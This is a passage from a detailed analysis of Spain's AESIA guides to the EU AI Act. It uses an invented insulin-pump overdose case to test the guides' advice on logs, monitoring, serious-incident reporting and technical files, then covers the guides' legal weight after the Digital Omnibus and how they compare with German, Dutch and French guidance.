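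Six months is a short time to keep a pump's logs, because a patient may not complain or claim compensation until much later. Keeping them longer would take little storage. A pump that adjusts the dose every five minutes makes about 52,000 entries in six months, or about 52 megabytes at one kilobyte each. Privacy is a better reason to delete logs early, since the entries are health data. One compromise would be to keep complete logs for two years, and after that only those linked to alerts or complaints. AESIA advises companies to authorise and document every deletion, and to keep any logs involved in legal proceedings.

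According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logging duty will apply to the pump from 2 August 2028.

### Monitoring the pumps in use

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, to check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. Hospitals may supply some of the data, but the provider is responsible for the monitoring. How much monitoring is required depends on the technology and its risks.

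In Guide 13, AESIA (2025) divides a monitoring system into four parts: software that collects indicators, a place to store them, automatic alerts and a screen where staff can analyse the results. An indicator is a measurement with a normal range and an explanation of what a value outside it could mean. AESIA suggests 27 of them, in four groups:

| Group | Examples | Would it reveal the wrong dose? |
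|---|---|---|
| AI system | Predictions per minute, response time, error rate, changes in the inputs | The error rate could, if the manufacturer can recognise a wrong dose |
| Infrastructure | Processor use, memory, temperature | Unlikely |
| User actions | Logins, requests per user | Unlikely |
| Security | Failed logins, unauthorised changes to files | Only if an attacker caused it |

In AESIA's example, a pump that normally makes about 45 predictions a minute suddenly makes 3,640. The system alerts the monitoring team by email or text message. The team checks the indicators and logs, finds that only one device is affected and decides that someone must inspect that device. The team then writes a report with a plain description of the system, the anomaly, when it started, its impact, the number of devices affected, the pump's settings and the action taken so far.

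The report is a good model, and the manufacturer could use it for the 5-unit dose too. But the alert would not have detected that dose, because version 3.2 could make its usual 45 predictions a minute and get all of them wrong.

Some of the ranges are also unsuitable for the pump. In an annex, AESIA gives the pump a normal range of 90 to 180 predictions a minute, so its usual rate of 45 would set off an alarm. AESIA also gives 70 to 99 mg/dL as the acceptable range for blood sugar, but doctors commonly aim for 70 to 180 in people with diabetes, so the alarm could sound for much of the day. A general example allows an error rate of up to 10%, which would mean about 29 wrong doses a day for a pump that adjusts the dose every five minutes.

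Indicators based on the patient's health would work better. The manufacturer could count how often blood sugar falls below 54 mg/dL within three hours of a dose, and compare each dose with the patient's usual dose at the same blood sugar level. AESIA warns that companies often can't measure errors in real time, but the pump's sensor shows within hours whether a dose was much too high.

The manufacturer should also calculate these indicators separately for each software version. Suppose it has installed version 3.2 on 500 of its 10,000 pumps, and dangerous lows on those pumps rise from 1 to 4 per 1,000 days of use. The rate for all pumps would rise only from 1 to 1.15, which could easily look like chance.

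#### Regular checks and the monitoring plan

AESIA also recommends regular tests and a record of past results. If a system's accuracy falls from 99.8% to 99.6% and then 99.2%, every result passes a 98% minimum, but together they show a decline.

Providers should explain the results clearly to deployers and authorities, but AESIA's example is wrong. AESIA takes 96% accuracy to mean that 96 of every 100 promotions the system recommended were right, but that describes precision. Accuracy, as AESIA defines it in the same guide's annex, also counts the employees the system did not recommend.

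The monitoring plan lists each task, how often to do it and who is responsible, and includes a draft incident report and staff training. When the guide came out, the Act required the Commission to adopt a template for the plan by 2 February 2026. The guide predates the Digital Omnibus, so companies should check the current text of Article 72 before copying AESIA's outline.

The pump's manufacturer can add the AI elements to the monitoring plan it already has under medical device law, as long as the protection is equivalent. AESIA's summary mentions only that such companies can use their existing mechanisms, so a reader could conclude that they need to add nothing.

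AESIA's advice for hospitals contains a more dangerous mistake. It says a deployer that can't reach the provider is responsible for "applying the necessary changes" and suspending use. Article 26 requires deployers to suspend a system that may present a risk, but it doesn't require them to change it. A hospital that altered the pump's software could destroy evidence or create a new fault. It should switch the patient to another form of treatment and leave the pump as it is.

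### When an incident is serious

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider reports it to the market surveillance authority of the member state where it happened. Article 73 sets these deadlines:

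| Incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The reporting deadlines run from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The provider must report sooner if it finds a link between the incident and the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It can send an incomplete report first and add the rest later. Guide 14 (AESIA, 2025) leaves widespread infringements out of its summary of the deadlines. These are, roughly, breaches of EU law that harm people in several member states, and they must be reported within two days. A company with customers across Europe could miss that deadline if it relied on the summary.

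After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The pump's manufacturer should therefore keep a copy of version 3.2 and contact the authority before replacing the software on the patient's pump.

The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. In the Spanish version of the guide, AESIA says these could include withdrawing the system temporarily or banning it, but the English version leaves this out.

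AESIA's five measures are all preparations: adding a reporting procedure to the company's quality management system, keeping contact details for the authority and for the provider, classifying the system and learning about fundamental rights. AESIA also recommends a document that certifies this knowledge. It doesn't suggest how to carry out the investigation, name the Spanish authorities or say how to contact them.

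In the guide's pump example, an alarm warns a doctor about an unusual dose, and the doctor opens a request in the provider's ticketing system. Hospitals need a phone number they can call at any hour for a problem like this, though a ticket may be enough for a question about an invoice.

AESIA also tells deployers to report to the authority only if they can't reach the provider. But Article 26 requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The hospital should therefore contact the authority even if the manufacturer answers at once.

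### Medical device law and the pump

Two days in hospital after losing consciousness would count as serious harm to health. But for medical devices, Article 73 requires providers to report only breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. Other incidents go through the reporting system for medical devices.

AESIA lists medical devices among the exceptions, but a few pages later it says that the pump "is not among the exceptions" and that its provider must report every incident. The Spanish original contains the same contradiction. AESIA reasons that any incident with the pump could affect the patient's life, which is a fundamental right. If that were enough, the exception would have almost no effect, because every dangerous fault in a medical device could affect someone's life.

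A more natural reading is that the manufacturer reports the overdose under medical device law. It would also report under the AI Act if, for example, version 3.2 gave wrong doses mainly to women because its training data came mostly from men. That could be discrimination as well as a safety problem.

The social aid example has the opposite mistake. AESIA says the system's provider has to report only breaches of fundamental rights because the system comes under Annex III. But that exception applies only if another EU law already imposes equivalent reporting duties on the provider, which AESIA's summary doesn't mention. A company that sells software for social aid probably has no such duties, so it would have to report every kind of serious incident.

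Medical device law also has its own deadlines, which AESIA doesn't mention. As adopted in 2017, the Medical Devices Regulation allows 15 days to report most serious incidents, 10 for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in someone's health, and 2 for a serious threat to public health. The manufacturer in the invented case would therefore have 10 days instead of the AI Act's 15.

It also covers near misses. Salud Castilla y León's *Notificación de incidentes con productos sanitarios*, a leaflet from a regional health service, defines an incident as a failure or problem that has had, or could have, serious consequences for health. If a nurse had stopped the 5-unit dose in time, the AI Act's definition would not cover the event because nobody was harmed, but the manufacturer might still have to report it as a medical device incident. AESIA's example is similar, as the alarm concerns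 the patient's next dose.

Spain already uses this system for insulin pumps. In its *Alerta de vigilancia de productos sanitarios* (2026), the national medicines agency (AEMPS) warned that some Tandem t:slim X2 pumps could stop delivering insulin after a speaker-related fault. The distributor was to give each affected centre the serial numbers.

#### The Commission's guidance

The Act required the Commission to publish guidance on serious incidents by 2 August 2025, but it missed that date and published a draft in September. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists warning authorities early about harmful patterns and making providers accountable among the aims of reporting. Latham & Watkins note that the draft comes with a reporting template and covers overlaps with other EU reporting duties. The consultation closed on 7 November 2025, and the law firm expected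 the final version to apply from 2 August 2026. No final version appears to be public as of early December 2026.

AESIA published its guide more than two months after the draft guidance came out, but still writes that the Commission will publish the guidance by August 2025. The guide is best used alongside the draft and its template.

The reporting duty may also apply earlier than companies expect. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the duty began to apply, two years before the pump's logging duty. It is unclear how much effect the reporting duty has before the main requirements for high-risk systems apply, but providers should have a reporting procedure ready now.

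### The technical file

Under Article 11, the provider must prepare the technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the minimum contents in nine points, which Guide 15 divides into 12 sections (AESIA, 2025). Most of the material comes from the work described in the other guides. The last column shows what investigators could learn from this material in the pump case.

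| Annex IV | Contents | Main guides | Question about the wrong dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | General description, versions, hardware, instructions | 8 | Did the hospital have the instructions for version 3.2? |
| 2 | Design, data, tests, oversight, planned changes, cybersecurity | 6 to 11 | Did anyone test the new version? |
| 3 | Operation, limits, foreseeable risks, input data | 5, 6, 9, 10 | Was an overdose a known risk? |
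| 4 | Why the performance metrics are suitable | 9, 10 | Did an average hide rare overdoses? |
| 5 | Risk management | 5 | Which control should have limited the dose? |
| 6 | Changes during the system's life | 15 | What did the update change? |
| 7 | Harmonised standards or other solutions | All | Which specifications did the developers follow? |
| 8 | EU declaration of conformity | 3 | Who signed it? |
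| 9 | Monitoring after sale | 12, 13 | Which alert should have gone off? |

AESIA suggests keeping the documentation in a wiki or a set of folders, with a master document that shows where everything is and a named person responsible for each section. Test reports need a date and a signature. The pump's manufacturer combines the AI documentation and the file that medical device law requires into one set.

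The guides themselves show how easily documentation becomes inconsistent. In Guide 15, AESIA bases the pump on a recurrent neural network, but in Guide 8 it rules out neural networks for the same pump. It also rejects blood oxygen as an input for being hard to measure accurately, although Guide 7 includes it. These are teaching examples, but in a real file the first contradiction would lead an inspector to ask which model the pump used.

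#### Planned and unplanned changes

AESIA recommends recording each change on an update sheet that gives the date, version, reason, test results and the parts of the file affected. The sheet for version 3.2 would be one of the first documents an investigator asked to see.

However, AESIA puts these sheets in the wrong part of the file. Point 2(f) of Annex IV covers changes that the provider planned in advance, while point 6 covers relevant changes over the system's life. AESIA's example for point 2(f) is a speed improvement that two customers of the promotion system requested after they had started using it. The provider had not planned that change at the first conformity assessment. Planned changes don't count as substantial modifications, so a manufacturer that filed version 3.2 under point 2(f) could wrongly assume that it didn't need a new conformity assessment.

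#### Keeping the file for ten years

Article 18 requires the provider to keep the file for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. The same applies to the quality management documents, the declaration of conformity and any decisions by a notified body. Under medical device law, the ten years run from the sale of the last device the declaration covers, so the pump's manufacturer should keep the file until the later date.

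The logs can be deleted much sooner. If the manufacturer kept them for only six months, an authority in 2035 could still read about the design of version 3.2 but might have no record of what the system did to the patient. The manufacturer should therefore copy the relevant logs into the incident report.

In AESIA's example, the provider of the promotion system also deposits the access details for its backup with a notary for ten years. This could help if the company closed, but passwords change and online services shut down. The company would need to update the details regularly and test whether someone else could open the backup.

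#### The simplified form for small firms

Small and medium-sized firms, including start-ups, may provide the information listed in Annex IV in a simplified way, but they must use a form from the Commission, which notified bodies have to accept. The form did not exist when the guide came out, and AESIA doesn't offer its own version.

AESIA also tells small firms that they may submit "equivalent documentation" that meets the same objectives. This option probably comes from a draft of the Act, because the adopted Article 11 provides for the form instead. A firm that shortens the file in its own way can't expect a notified body to accept it. The form simplifies only how the firm presents its results, so it will do little to reduce the work of testing the pump or checking its data.

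Slightly larger companies should check whether they can use it too. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amendment added small mid-cap companies to the firms the Act's innovation measures are particularly meant to help.

### How much work this takes

AESIA gives no estimate of the hours or money needed for any of these tasks, and SEDIA does not appear to have published the sandbox companies' own estimates.

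Some of the work the guides ask for is unnecessary. For example, Annex IV requires the provider's name, but under that heading AESIA asks for the roles and qualifications of the people who built the system. AESIA also sets a minimum list of 22 monitoring indicators, not counting the security ones. The list includes processor use, logins and temperature, although Article 72 requires only a monitoring system proportionate to the technology and its risks. If a company checked all 22 every hour and each gave a false alarm once in 100 checks, its staff would get about five false alarms a day and might pay less attention to a real one.

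Keeping the file up to date is likely to take more work over time than writing the first version. Even the speed improvement in AESIA's example changes four parts of the documentation. A firm that releases an update every two weeks and spends ten hours documenting each one would spend 260 hours a year on this, or about seven weeks of full-time work. Software can reduce the work by automatically recording version numbers, test results and the list of components, but someone still has to explain why each change was safe.

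A small firm that is still building its system should set up its logs, version history and test records first, because it can't later recreate records it didn't keep, such as the log of a dose the pump delivered. It can write the description of the pump's design later, as long as it finishes before the pump goes on sale.

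## What legal weight the guides carry after the 2026 amendment

Following every step in the guides does not show that a company's system complies with the AI Act. AESIA's *Resources for using AI* (2025), the web page that hosts the guides, says they are not binding and do not replace or develop the law.

### What "non-binding" means

The guides give no presumption of conformity, unlike harmonised standards and common specifications, so a provider that has followed Guide 5 still has to show that it meets Article 9. Even the EU's own codes of practice for AI give no such presumption, according to a recital in the amendment's adopted text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

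Article 70(8) of the Act allows national authorities to publish guidance and advise companies, taking the Commission's guidance into account, but gives this advice no legal effect. Courts interpret the Act itself, and so do authorities in other member states. A company in Valencia that sells promotion software in Germany will deal with a German authority, which may consider a risk appetite of 4 far too high.

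The guides can still help a company that has breached the Act. When authorities set a fine, Article 99 requires them to consider the technical and organisational measures the company took and whether it acted negligently. Dated checklists and test records, with reasons for the choices made, are useful evidence on both points. They could reduce a fine, but they would not make the system lawful.

Relying on a mistake in a guide is riskier. In *Schenker*, a competition case from 2013, the EU's Court of Justice held that companies could be fined even if legal advice or a national authority's decision had led them to think their conduct was lawful. The AI Act is a different law, but a court could well reason the same way about guides that describe themselves as non-binding. For example, a company that sells social aid software and follows Guide 14's advice to report only breaches of fundamental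 rights would have a weak defence.

### Will supervisors expect companies to follow the guides?

There is a good argument that the guides will influence how the Act is enforced. Several authorities that may enforce it helped prepare them, and with few standards available, the guides are an obvious place for inspectors to learn what an adequate log or bias test looks like. An inspector who finds that the developers tested their own model can cite Guide 4 and ask why, and a company that has no answer will look careless.

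The Spanish government also wants official advice to match supervision. Its AI bill, the *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026), would let only authorities with powers under the AI Act set up new sandboxes. According to the bill's memorandum, this is because the advice companies receive there should be uniform and in line with supervisory criteria.

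The bill strongly supports the opposing argument that only the Act and the standards count. Under Article 8 of the bill, supervisors must take the Commission's guidelines into account in every case, but the article does not mention the Spanish guides. The amended AI Act also requires member states to consider the Commission's guidelines when they set their rules on penalties. The bill's offences for providers are breaches of the Act, and ignoring a guide is not one of them.

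AESIA would also supervise only two of the five example systems:

| System | Supervisor under the bill |
|---|---|
| Staff promotion | AESIA |
| Social aid | AESIA |
| Attendance control | Data protection authorities |
| False police reports | General Council of the Judiciary |
| Insulin pump | The existing authority for medical devices |

Guide 1 assigns police uses to the data protection agency, so its annex no longer matches the bill. In *Buen uso y gobernanza de la IA* (2026), the prime minister's office (La Moncloa) calls AESIA the "árbitro" (referee) among the supervisors. That overstates its power, because AESIA would chair a joint commission of supervisors whose decisions would not bind the General Council of the Judiciary or independent authorities.

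The second argument is right about the law, but the first is probably a fair prediction of how AESIA's inspections will go. A company does not have to adopt a measure just because a guide recommends it. But if it leaves out a measure that seems relevant, or departs from a guide because the guide is wrong, it should write down why, which may take only a few lines.

### Can AESIA impose fines?

AESIA almost certainly cannot impose fines yet, at least under the AI Act. El Plural's report that it has had this power since August 2025 probably confuses EU and Spanish law. The Act's chapter on penalties began to apply that month, and €35 million is the fixed amount in its maximum fine for banned practices. But Article 99 leaves the detailed rules to each member state.

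Spain's rules on penalties are in the bill. According to its memorandum, only a law can define offences, grade the penalties and give an authority the power to impose them. AESIA's founding statute is a royal decree, which ranks below a law. In May 2026, the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública also presented the bill as the measure that would identify the supervisors and establish the penalties. This part of the bill would have been largely unnecessary if AESIA already had full powers to fine companies.

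The bill does not appear to have become law as of early December 2026. Congress, the lower house of parliament, sent it to the economy committee on 8 June and published it on 12 June. A congressional dossier from August still describes it as a bill, and its progress since then is unclear. As an organic law, a special category in the Spanish constitution, it needs an absolute majority in Congress, or 176 of 350 votes.

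If parliament approves the text as published, it will create three classes of offence:

| Class | Examples |
|---|---|
| Very serious | Using a banned practice, failing to report a serious incident |
| Serious | Selling a high-risk system that does not meet the core requirements, having no quality management system, skipping the conformity assessment |
| Minor | Failing to demonstrate conformity when an authority asks, not drawing up the EU declaration of conformity |

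The first row makes the mistakes in Guide 14 more worrying, because a provider that fails to report an incident after misreading the exceptions would commit an offence in the same class as using a banned system. The offence in the last row is classed surprisingly low. A provider that can't demonstrate conformity may well have a system that doesn't comply, in which case the authority could also pursue the more serious offence.

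Public bodies would receive warnings and orders to correct the problem instead of fines. If the social aid system discriminated against applicants, its supplier could face a fine, but the authority using it would not.

Most of the duties the guides explain do not apply yet, so the missing penalties matter less than they might seem to. But companies must already obey the Act's bans and tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. The data protection agency can also fine companies that misuse personal data, whether or not AI is involved.

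### New dates for high-risk systems

The Digital Omnibus is the first formal set of amendments to the AI Act, according to Lewis Silkin. The European Parliament and Council say they postponed the high-risk duties mainly because standards and other guidance were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III, such as the promotion system, and from 2 August 2028 to those in Annex I, such as the insulin pump. These dates will not move automatically if the standards are late again.

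The amendment postponed Articles 6 to 27, except for a provision about Commission guidelines. These articles contain the classification rules, the core requirements and most of the duties of providers and deployers. The amendment did not postpone the duties on monitoring and incident reporting, but a provider could argue that it has nothing to report until the rules that make a system high-risk apply. Reporting a serious incident is safer than relying on that argument.

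Many existing products will have even longer to comply. If a provider lawfully sells the first unit of a system before the relevant date, it can go on selling the same model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. An employee promotion system launched in November 2027 could stay on sale unchanged for years, while an identical product launched a month later would have to comply immediately. If the first provider significantly redesigned its system in 2029, it would have to meet all the requirements, including the conformity assessment.

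Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if nobody changes them. The regional authority in the social aid example may be exempt for some time, but it would benefit from working through the guides now because replacing biased training data or adding logs to an old system could take more than a year.

### What is now out of date

The amendment leaves the text of Articles 9, 12, 13, 14, 15 and 73 unchanged. Eight of the 13 technical guides explain these articles, so most of the technical advice is as useful as it was in 2025. The other five guides cover articles that the amendment changed, and Guide 1 needs several corrections too.

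| Guides | The law when the guides came out | The law now |
|---|---|---|
| All technical guides | High-risk duties apply from August 2026 for Annex III and August 2027 for Annex I | They apply from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
| 1 | The original list of banned practices | Two more bans, on AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, apply from 2 December 2026 |
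| 1 | Companies must ensure, as far as they can, that staff know enough about AI | They must take measures to support staff's knowledge, but need not guarantee any particular level |
| 1 and 3 | AI in machinery must meet the Act's requirements directly | The requirements will come through the EU's Machinery Regulation |
| 3 | Notified bodies for medical devices can assess AI under their existing designation if they meet certain conditions | They must also apply for designation under the AI Act by late January 2028 |
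| 4 | Only microenterprises may simplify parts of their quality management system | Small and medium-sized firms may too, if they have no partner or linked companies |
| 7 | Article 10(5) lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to find and correct bias | Article 4a replaces it and also covers deployers and other AI systems |
| 13 | The Commission must adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan by February 2026 | It must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027 |
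| 14 | Providers report serious incidents to national authorities | Some providers must report to the Commission's AI Office instead |
| 15 | Small and medium-sized firms may use a simplified documentation form | Small mid-caps, which have just outgrown that category, may use it too |

Article 4a allows, but does not require, the newly included companies to use sensitive data to test for bias. The quality management concession depends on the Commission, which still has to explain which elements small firms can simplify.

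#### Machinery and safety components

The amendment changes the most for machinery manufacturers. The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's core requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring and incidents. The guides can therefore still help manufacturers prepare, but manufacturers will have to check their final documents against the Machinery Regulation.

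The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component. A system used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance, convenience or performance does not count, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. This exclusion could apply to the Airbus assistant in the sandbox, which answers questions about work instructions. Helping an operator find a page in a manual is user assistance, but if the assistant gave the wrong torque for an important bolt, it could endanger people. The provider would have to examine what the answers are used for before deciding that the assistant is not a safety component.

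#### The insulin pump

The notified body must now assess the pump manufacturer's quality management system under Article 17 as well as the AI system. The manufacturer should therefore expect an outside check of the AI part of its quality management.

The Commission can also limit overlapping AI duties for products whose existing laws protect people at least as well as the AI Act. It must first specify where this is the case, by 2 August 2027. The pump's manufacturer can't plan on this yet, because the Commission still has to identify both the products and the duties.

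#### Suppliers and fines

Companies that build on another firm's model gain some bargaining power. Under the amendment, breaching Article 25's duty to make a written agreement can now lead to a fine, so model suppliers have more reason to cooperate.

The AI Office also becomes the sole supervisor of some systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider or another company in its group. For those providers, the Commission's expectations will matter much more than AESIA's. This rule would not cover the Airbus assistant, because Airbus developed it on Google's model.

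Small mid-caps will face lower maximum fines for most offences. For example, one with a worldwide turnover of €100 million could previously be fined up to €15 million for breaching the high-risk requirements, because the higher of two limits applied. Now the lower limit applies, which is 3% of turnover, or €3 million.

### Has AESIA revised the guides?

AESIA promised to update the guides once the EU approved the Digital Omnibus, and to revise them periodically as standards and Commission guidelines appeared. That amendment took effect in July 2026, but it is unclear whether AESIA has since published any revised guides.

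A copy of Guide 7 that still cites Article 10(5) for the rules on sensitive data does not reflect the amendment, whatever its date. A date of 10 December 2025 on the opening page also suggests that a file is the original, but is less reliable than the text.

The guides will need more than one revision, because the Commission must publish guidance on combining the AI Act with product laws by 1 August 2027 and on monitoring plans a month later. Companies should keep a dated copy of each guide they use, so they can show which advice was current when they made a decision.

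### Where the European standards stand

AESIA presents the guides as a temporary substitute for harmonised standards. How long they serve that purpose depends on the subject, and for quality management that period has largely ended. EN 18286, the standard announced in October 2026, is now a better starting point than Guide 4, which could refer only to a draft.

Two other draft European standards, marked by the prefix "prEN", cover the same subjects as some of the guides. The first, prEN 18228, covers risk management (Guide 5). The second, prEN 18229-1, covers logs (Guide 12), transparency (Guide 8) and human oversight (Guide 6). Neither appears to have a reference in the Official Journal as of early December 2026, so following them gives no presumption of conformity. Their requirements can still change before publication, and it is unclear how close they are to completion.

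Companies can already check the guides' advice against the draft standards. If a draft requires a test that a guide omits, adding the test early may save work later. But a company should not redesign a product around a draft's exact wording.

The amended Act also requires the Commission to request joint standards that help companies meet the AI Act and product laws together. These could spare the pump's manufacturer from reconciling two sets of instructions. But the European Parliament and Council want the joint standards to build on the separate ones for each law, so the joint standards are likely to take longer than the AI standards that companies are already waiting for.

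A high-risk system that meets the relevant requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, as far as its declaration of conformity covers them. Following Guide 11 on cybersecurity has no comparable legal effect. A company that sells connected software should first find out whether the Cyber Resilience Act applies to it, then use the guide for threats specific to AI, such as poisoned training data.

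## How others have used the guides, and how they compare with other national guidance

AESIA writes on the guides' web page that they "will provide a basis for the Commission's working group" that is developing the European guidelines. That would extend the guides' influence to companies across the EU, but there is little public evidence so far that the group has used them as a basis.

### The Commission's own guidelines

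The European Commission's draft guidelines on classification came out five months after the Spanish guides, but their general chapter does not mention Spain, AESIA or the guides. The Commission credits a stakeholder consultation and input from member states through the AI Board, a body of national representatives that advises it. It also names no Spanish source on the page that presents the draft.

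Spain has a seat on the AI Board, so its officials may well have passed on what they learned. Outsiders can't tell, because the Commission does not attribute points to particular governments. Similar content would not prove much. For example, the Commission and AESIA both classify systems largely by purpose, but the Act requires them to. If a distinctive Spanish idea, such as Guide 6's forced error mode, appeared in a Commission document, that would be better evidence.

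The Spanish guides also offer little help with classification, since they don't explain the exemption in Article 6(3). The Commission's draft is already more useful for some of AESIA's own examples. Under the draft, a provider that advertises high-risk uses cannot avoid the high-risk category by excluding those uses in its terms of service. If a company sold AESIA's door-opening camera with a brochure about automatic timesheets, the camera could therefore count as a high-risk system.

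For now, AESIA's statement is best read as a prediction. The Commission's planned guidelines on how to meet the high-risk requirements will be a fairer test of it, because most of the technical guides cover the same subject. The Commission also intends to collect practical cases through national sandboxes, which gives Spain a way to contribute.

The Spanish government also cites praise from the EU, though this praise does not show that any EU institution has reused the guides. In December 2025, the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública said that an EU report on the "Digital Decade" had recognised the project as pioneering. The ministry added that the project was serving as international best practice, but did not name a country that had copied it. It later reported that a representative of the Commission's AI Office had praised the sandbox at the closing event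 in June 2026.

### Visitors from Poland and Lithuania

The best-documented foreign interest comes from Poland and Lithuania. esRadio's *La Aesia recibe en La Coruña a delegaciones de Polonia y Lituania* (2026) reported on 30 September that officials from both countries had visited AESIA in A Coruña as part of an EU-funded project on applying the AI Act. AESIA explained how it supervises AI and supports companies, and advised the officials on technical knowledge, regulatory approaches and practical experience. The report does not mention the guides. AESIA probably showed them to its visitors, but there is no sign that either country plans to adopt or translate them.

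The project won its funding against more than 300 other applications, according to Código Cero's *A AESIA recibe na Coruña a delegacións de Polonia e Lituania* (2026). That figure probably covers all applications to the Technical Support Instrument, the EU programme that paid for the project, not just those on AI. In 2026 the European Commission approved seven projects under this programme for Spain alone, including a virtual police station and an exchange on preventing wildfires. The Commission lists the AI project as a "study visit project", which suggests it is fairly modest.

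The two countries have a particular reason to be interested in a dedicated AI agency. In March 2026, the Blavatnik School of Government's *The AI Act's enforcement gap* identified them as the only member states that had chosen a single body to supervise AI. France planned to involve 14 bodies. AESIA would have a less central role than its visitors' authorities, because it would share the work with several other Spanish supervisors.

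Spain could also borrow from Poland's draft AI law, which, according to the think tank interface, provides for binding opinions on individual cases. A company with an unusual product could ask the regulator a question and rely on the answer. The Spanish guides reach far more companies at once, but they give no certainty to a company that finds its own case unclear, like the maker of the door camera. Binding opinions would take a lot of staff time, however, and AESIA has only about 50 employees.

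### A newer guide for Spanish public bodies

In November 2026 Spain's Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública published *Guía para la adopción ética de la inteligencia artificial*, a guide to AI for public bodies. Neither its table of contents nor its opening section mentions the 16 guides, so it is unclear how much the document draws on them.

The new guide covers some of what the earlier set lacks. It has a chapter of about 12 pages on procurement, which matters because public bodies buy much of their software. None of the 16 guides is devoted to that subject. The new guide also explains which roles a public body can have under the Act and takes the Digital Omnibus into account.

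The new guide's first principle is that people always make the final administrative decision. This conflicts with Guide 2's social aid example, in which the system decides who gets aid and an official only chooses the amount within a range. An authority that copied the example would break the ministry's principle, so it should follow the newer guide instead.

### What companies and lawyers have written

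As of early December 2026, no trade body or company outside the sandbox appears to have published an account of working with the guides. A few firms may still have used them, since companies rarely publicise how they prepare for an inspection.

AESIA's director, Alberto Gago, presented the guides to a Galician business club in October and said that the Spanish experience had become a reference for applying the Act, according to Código Cero's *A AESIA alíase coas empresas* (2026). He also reported that AESIA's enquiry service had dealt with more than 1,200 requests. The requests show that people want help, but they were about AI and the new rules in general. A count of the questions about each guide would be more informative, especially if it showed which passages confused readers.

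Lawyers have mostly summarized the guides. ECIJA's *AESIA publishes 16 guidelines for implementing the European AI Regulation* (2025), for example, lists the three parts of the set and their main subjects. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer combined all 16 guides into a single English document so that readers could see how the requirements fit together. Having them in one document also makes contradictions easier to find, such as the one over the insulin pump's neural network. But the firm compiled it before the Digital Omnibus became law, so readers should check it against the current text of the Act.

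Although the guides address the Spanish market, Rozanska, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells, thinks they may influence how other regulators approach the Act. This is plausible, because a regulator with no guidance of its own has good reason to start from someone else's. Covington, another law firm, describes the guides as a practical roadmap. But law firms win clients by explaining new rules, so their notes are unlikely to contain much criticism.

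#### Criticism that is missing

Detailed criticism of the guides is hard to find anywhere, although there is plenty to criticise.

Length is the most obvious problem. At two minutes a page, the 761 pages take about 25 hours to read, not counting the time needed to test models and fill in checklists. The ministry answers that the guides are modular and offer different levels of detail to suit different companies. This helps a company that wants an introduction, but even a small provider of a high-risk system has to meet all the core requirements. AESIA also presents the guides as a way to reduce the regulatory burden on small firms, but nobody can check this without an estimate of what following them costs.

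The English translation is a bigger problem for the guides' influence abroad than for Spanish companies. AESIA calls the Digital Omnibus the "Digital Bus" on one of its English pages. That mistake is harmless, but a Polish official who reads the guides in English could easily miss a wrong article number or a changed legal term.

It is also unclear how far the guides are meant for deployers. AESIA's notice on the guides includes companies that deploy AI among the intended readers, whereas the ministry's press release addresses Spanish companies that develop it. The contents fit the ministry's description better. The three guides that Guide 2 assigns to deployers total 95 pages, an eighth of the set. Some of the other guides also have advice for deployers, but a hospital or town council would have to search for it.

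### German, Dutch and French guidance

Covington briefly describes three examples of guidance from other countries. The German guidance covers high-risk classification and safety standards. The Dutch guide outlines the Act's risk categories and duties and gives practical steps. France's data protection authority, CNIL, has published recommendations on using personal data in AI, which mainly concern the GDPR.

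| | Spain | Germany | Netherlands | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Main readers** | Providers of high-risk systems | Companies that need to classify a system | Organisations that develop or use AI | Organisations that use personal data in AI |
| **Detail** | 761 pages on most of the high-risk duties | Particular subjects | An overview of the Act | Detailed topics, such as labelling data and secure development |
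| **Tools** | 12 spreadsheet checklists | An online questionnaire | Practical steps in the guide | Checklists |
| **Trial on real systems** | Yes, with 12 systems | None reported | None reported | None reported |

The German questionnaire, from the Federal Network Agency, helps companies find out whether and how the Act applies to them.

The trial most clearly sets the Spanish guides apart from other countries' guidance, even though its results are unpublished. The Spanish guides also cover far more of the duties for high-risk systems.

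The four countries' documents mostly serve different purposes, so a company may want more than one of them. The provider of the staff promotion system, for example, could use the German material to check whether the system is high-risk and the Dutch guide to get an overview of its duties. The French recommendations could help it decide how to handle employees' past appraisals lawfully, and the Spanish guides would help it plan tests and keep records.

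The French and Spanish documents both cover labelling, which AESIA treats mainly as a question of cost and quality. CNIL starts from data protection, so its recommendations are a useful second opinion on matters such as whether the people labelling the appraisals need to see employees' names.

The Dutch guide is an overview, so it is probably a better place to start than Spain's guides for a company that knows nothing about the Act. A company that already knows its product is high-risk will need more detail.

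Spain's data protection agency has also published guidance on AI agents. Rozanska reports that it warns about opacity, manipulation and users' control over these systems. Companies that build agents would benefit from reading it alongside the 16 guides, because few of the guides' worked examples suit them.

### One law, many guides

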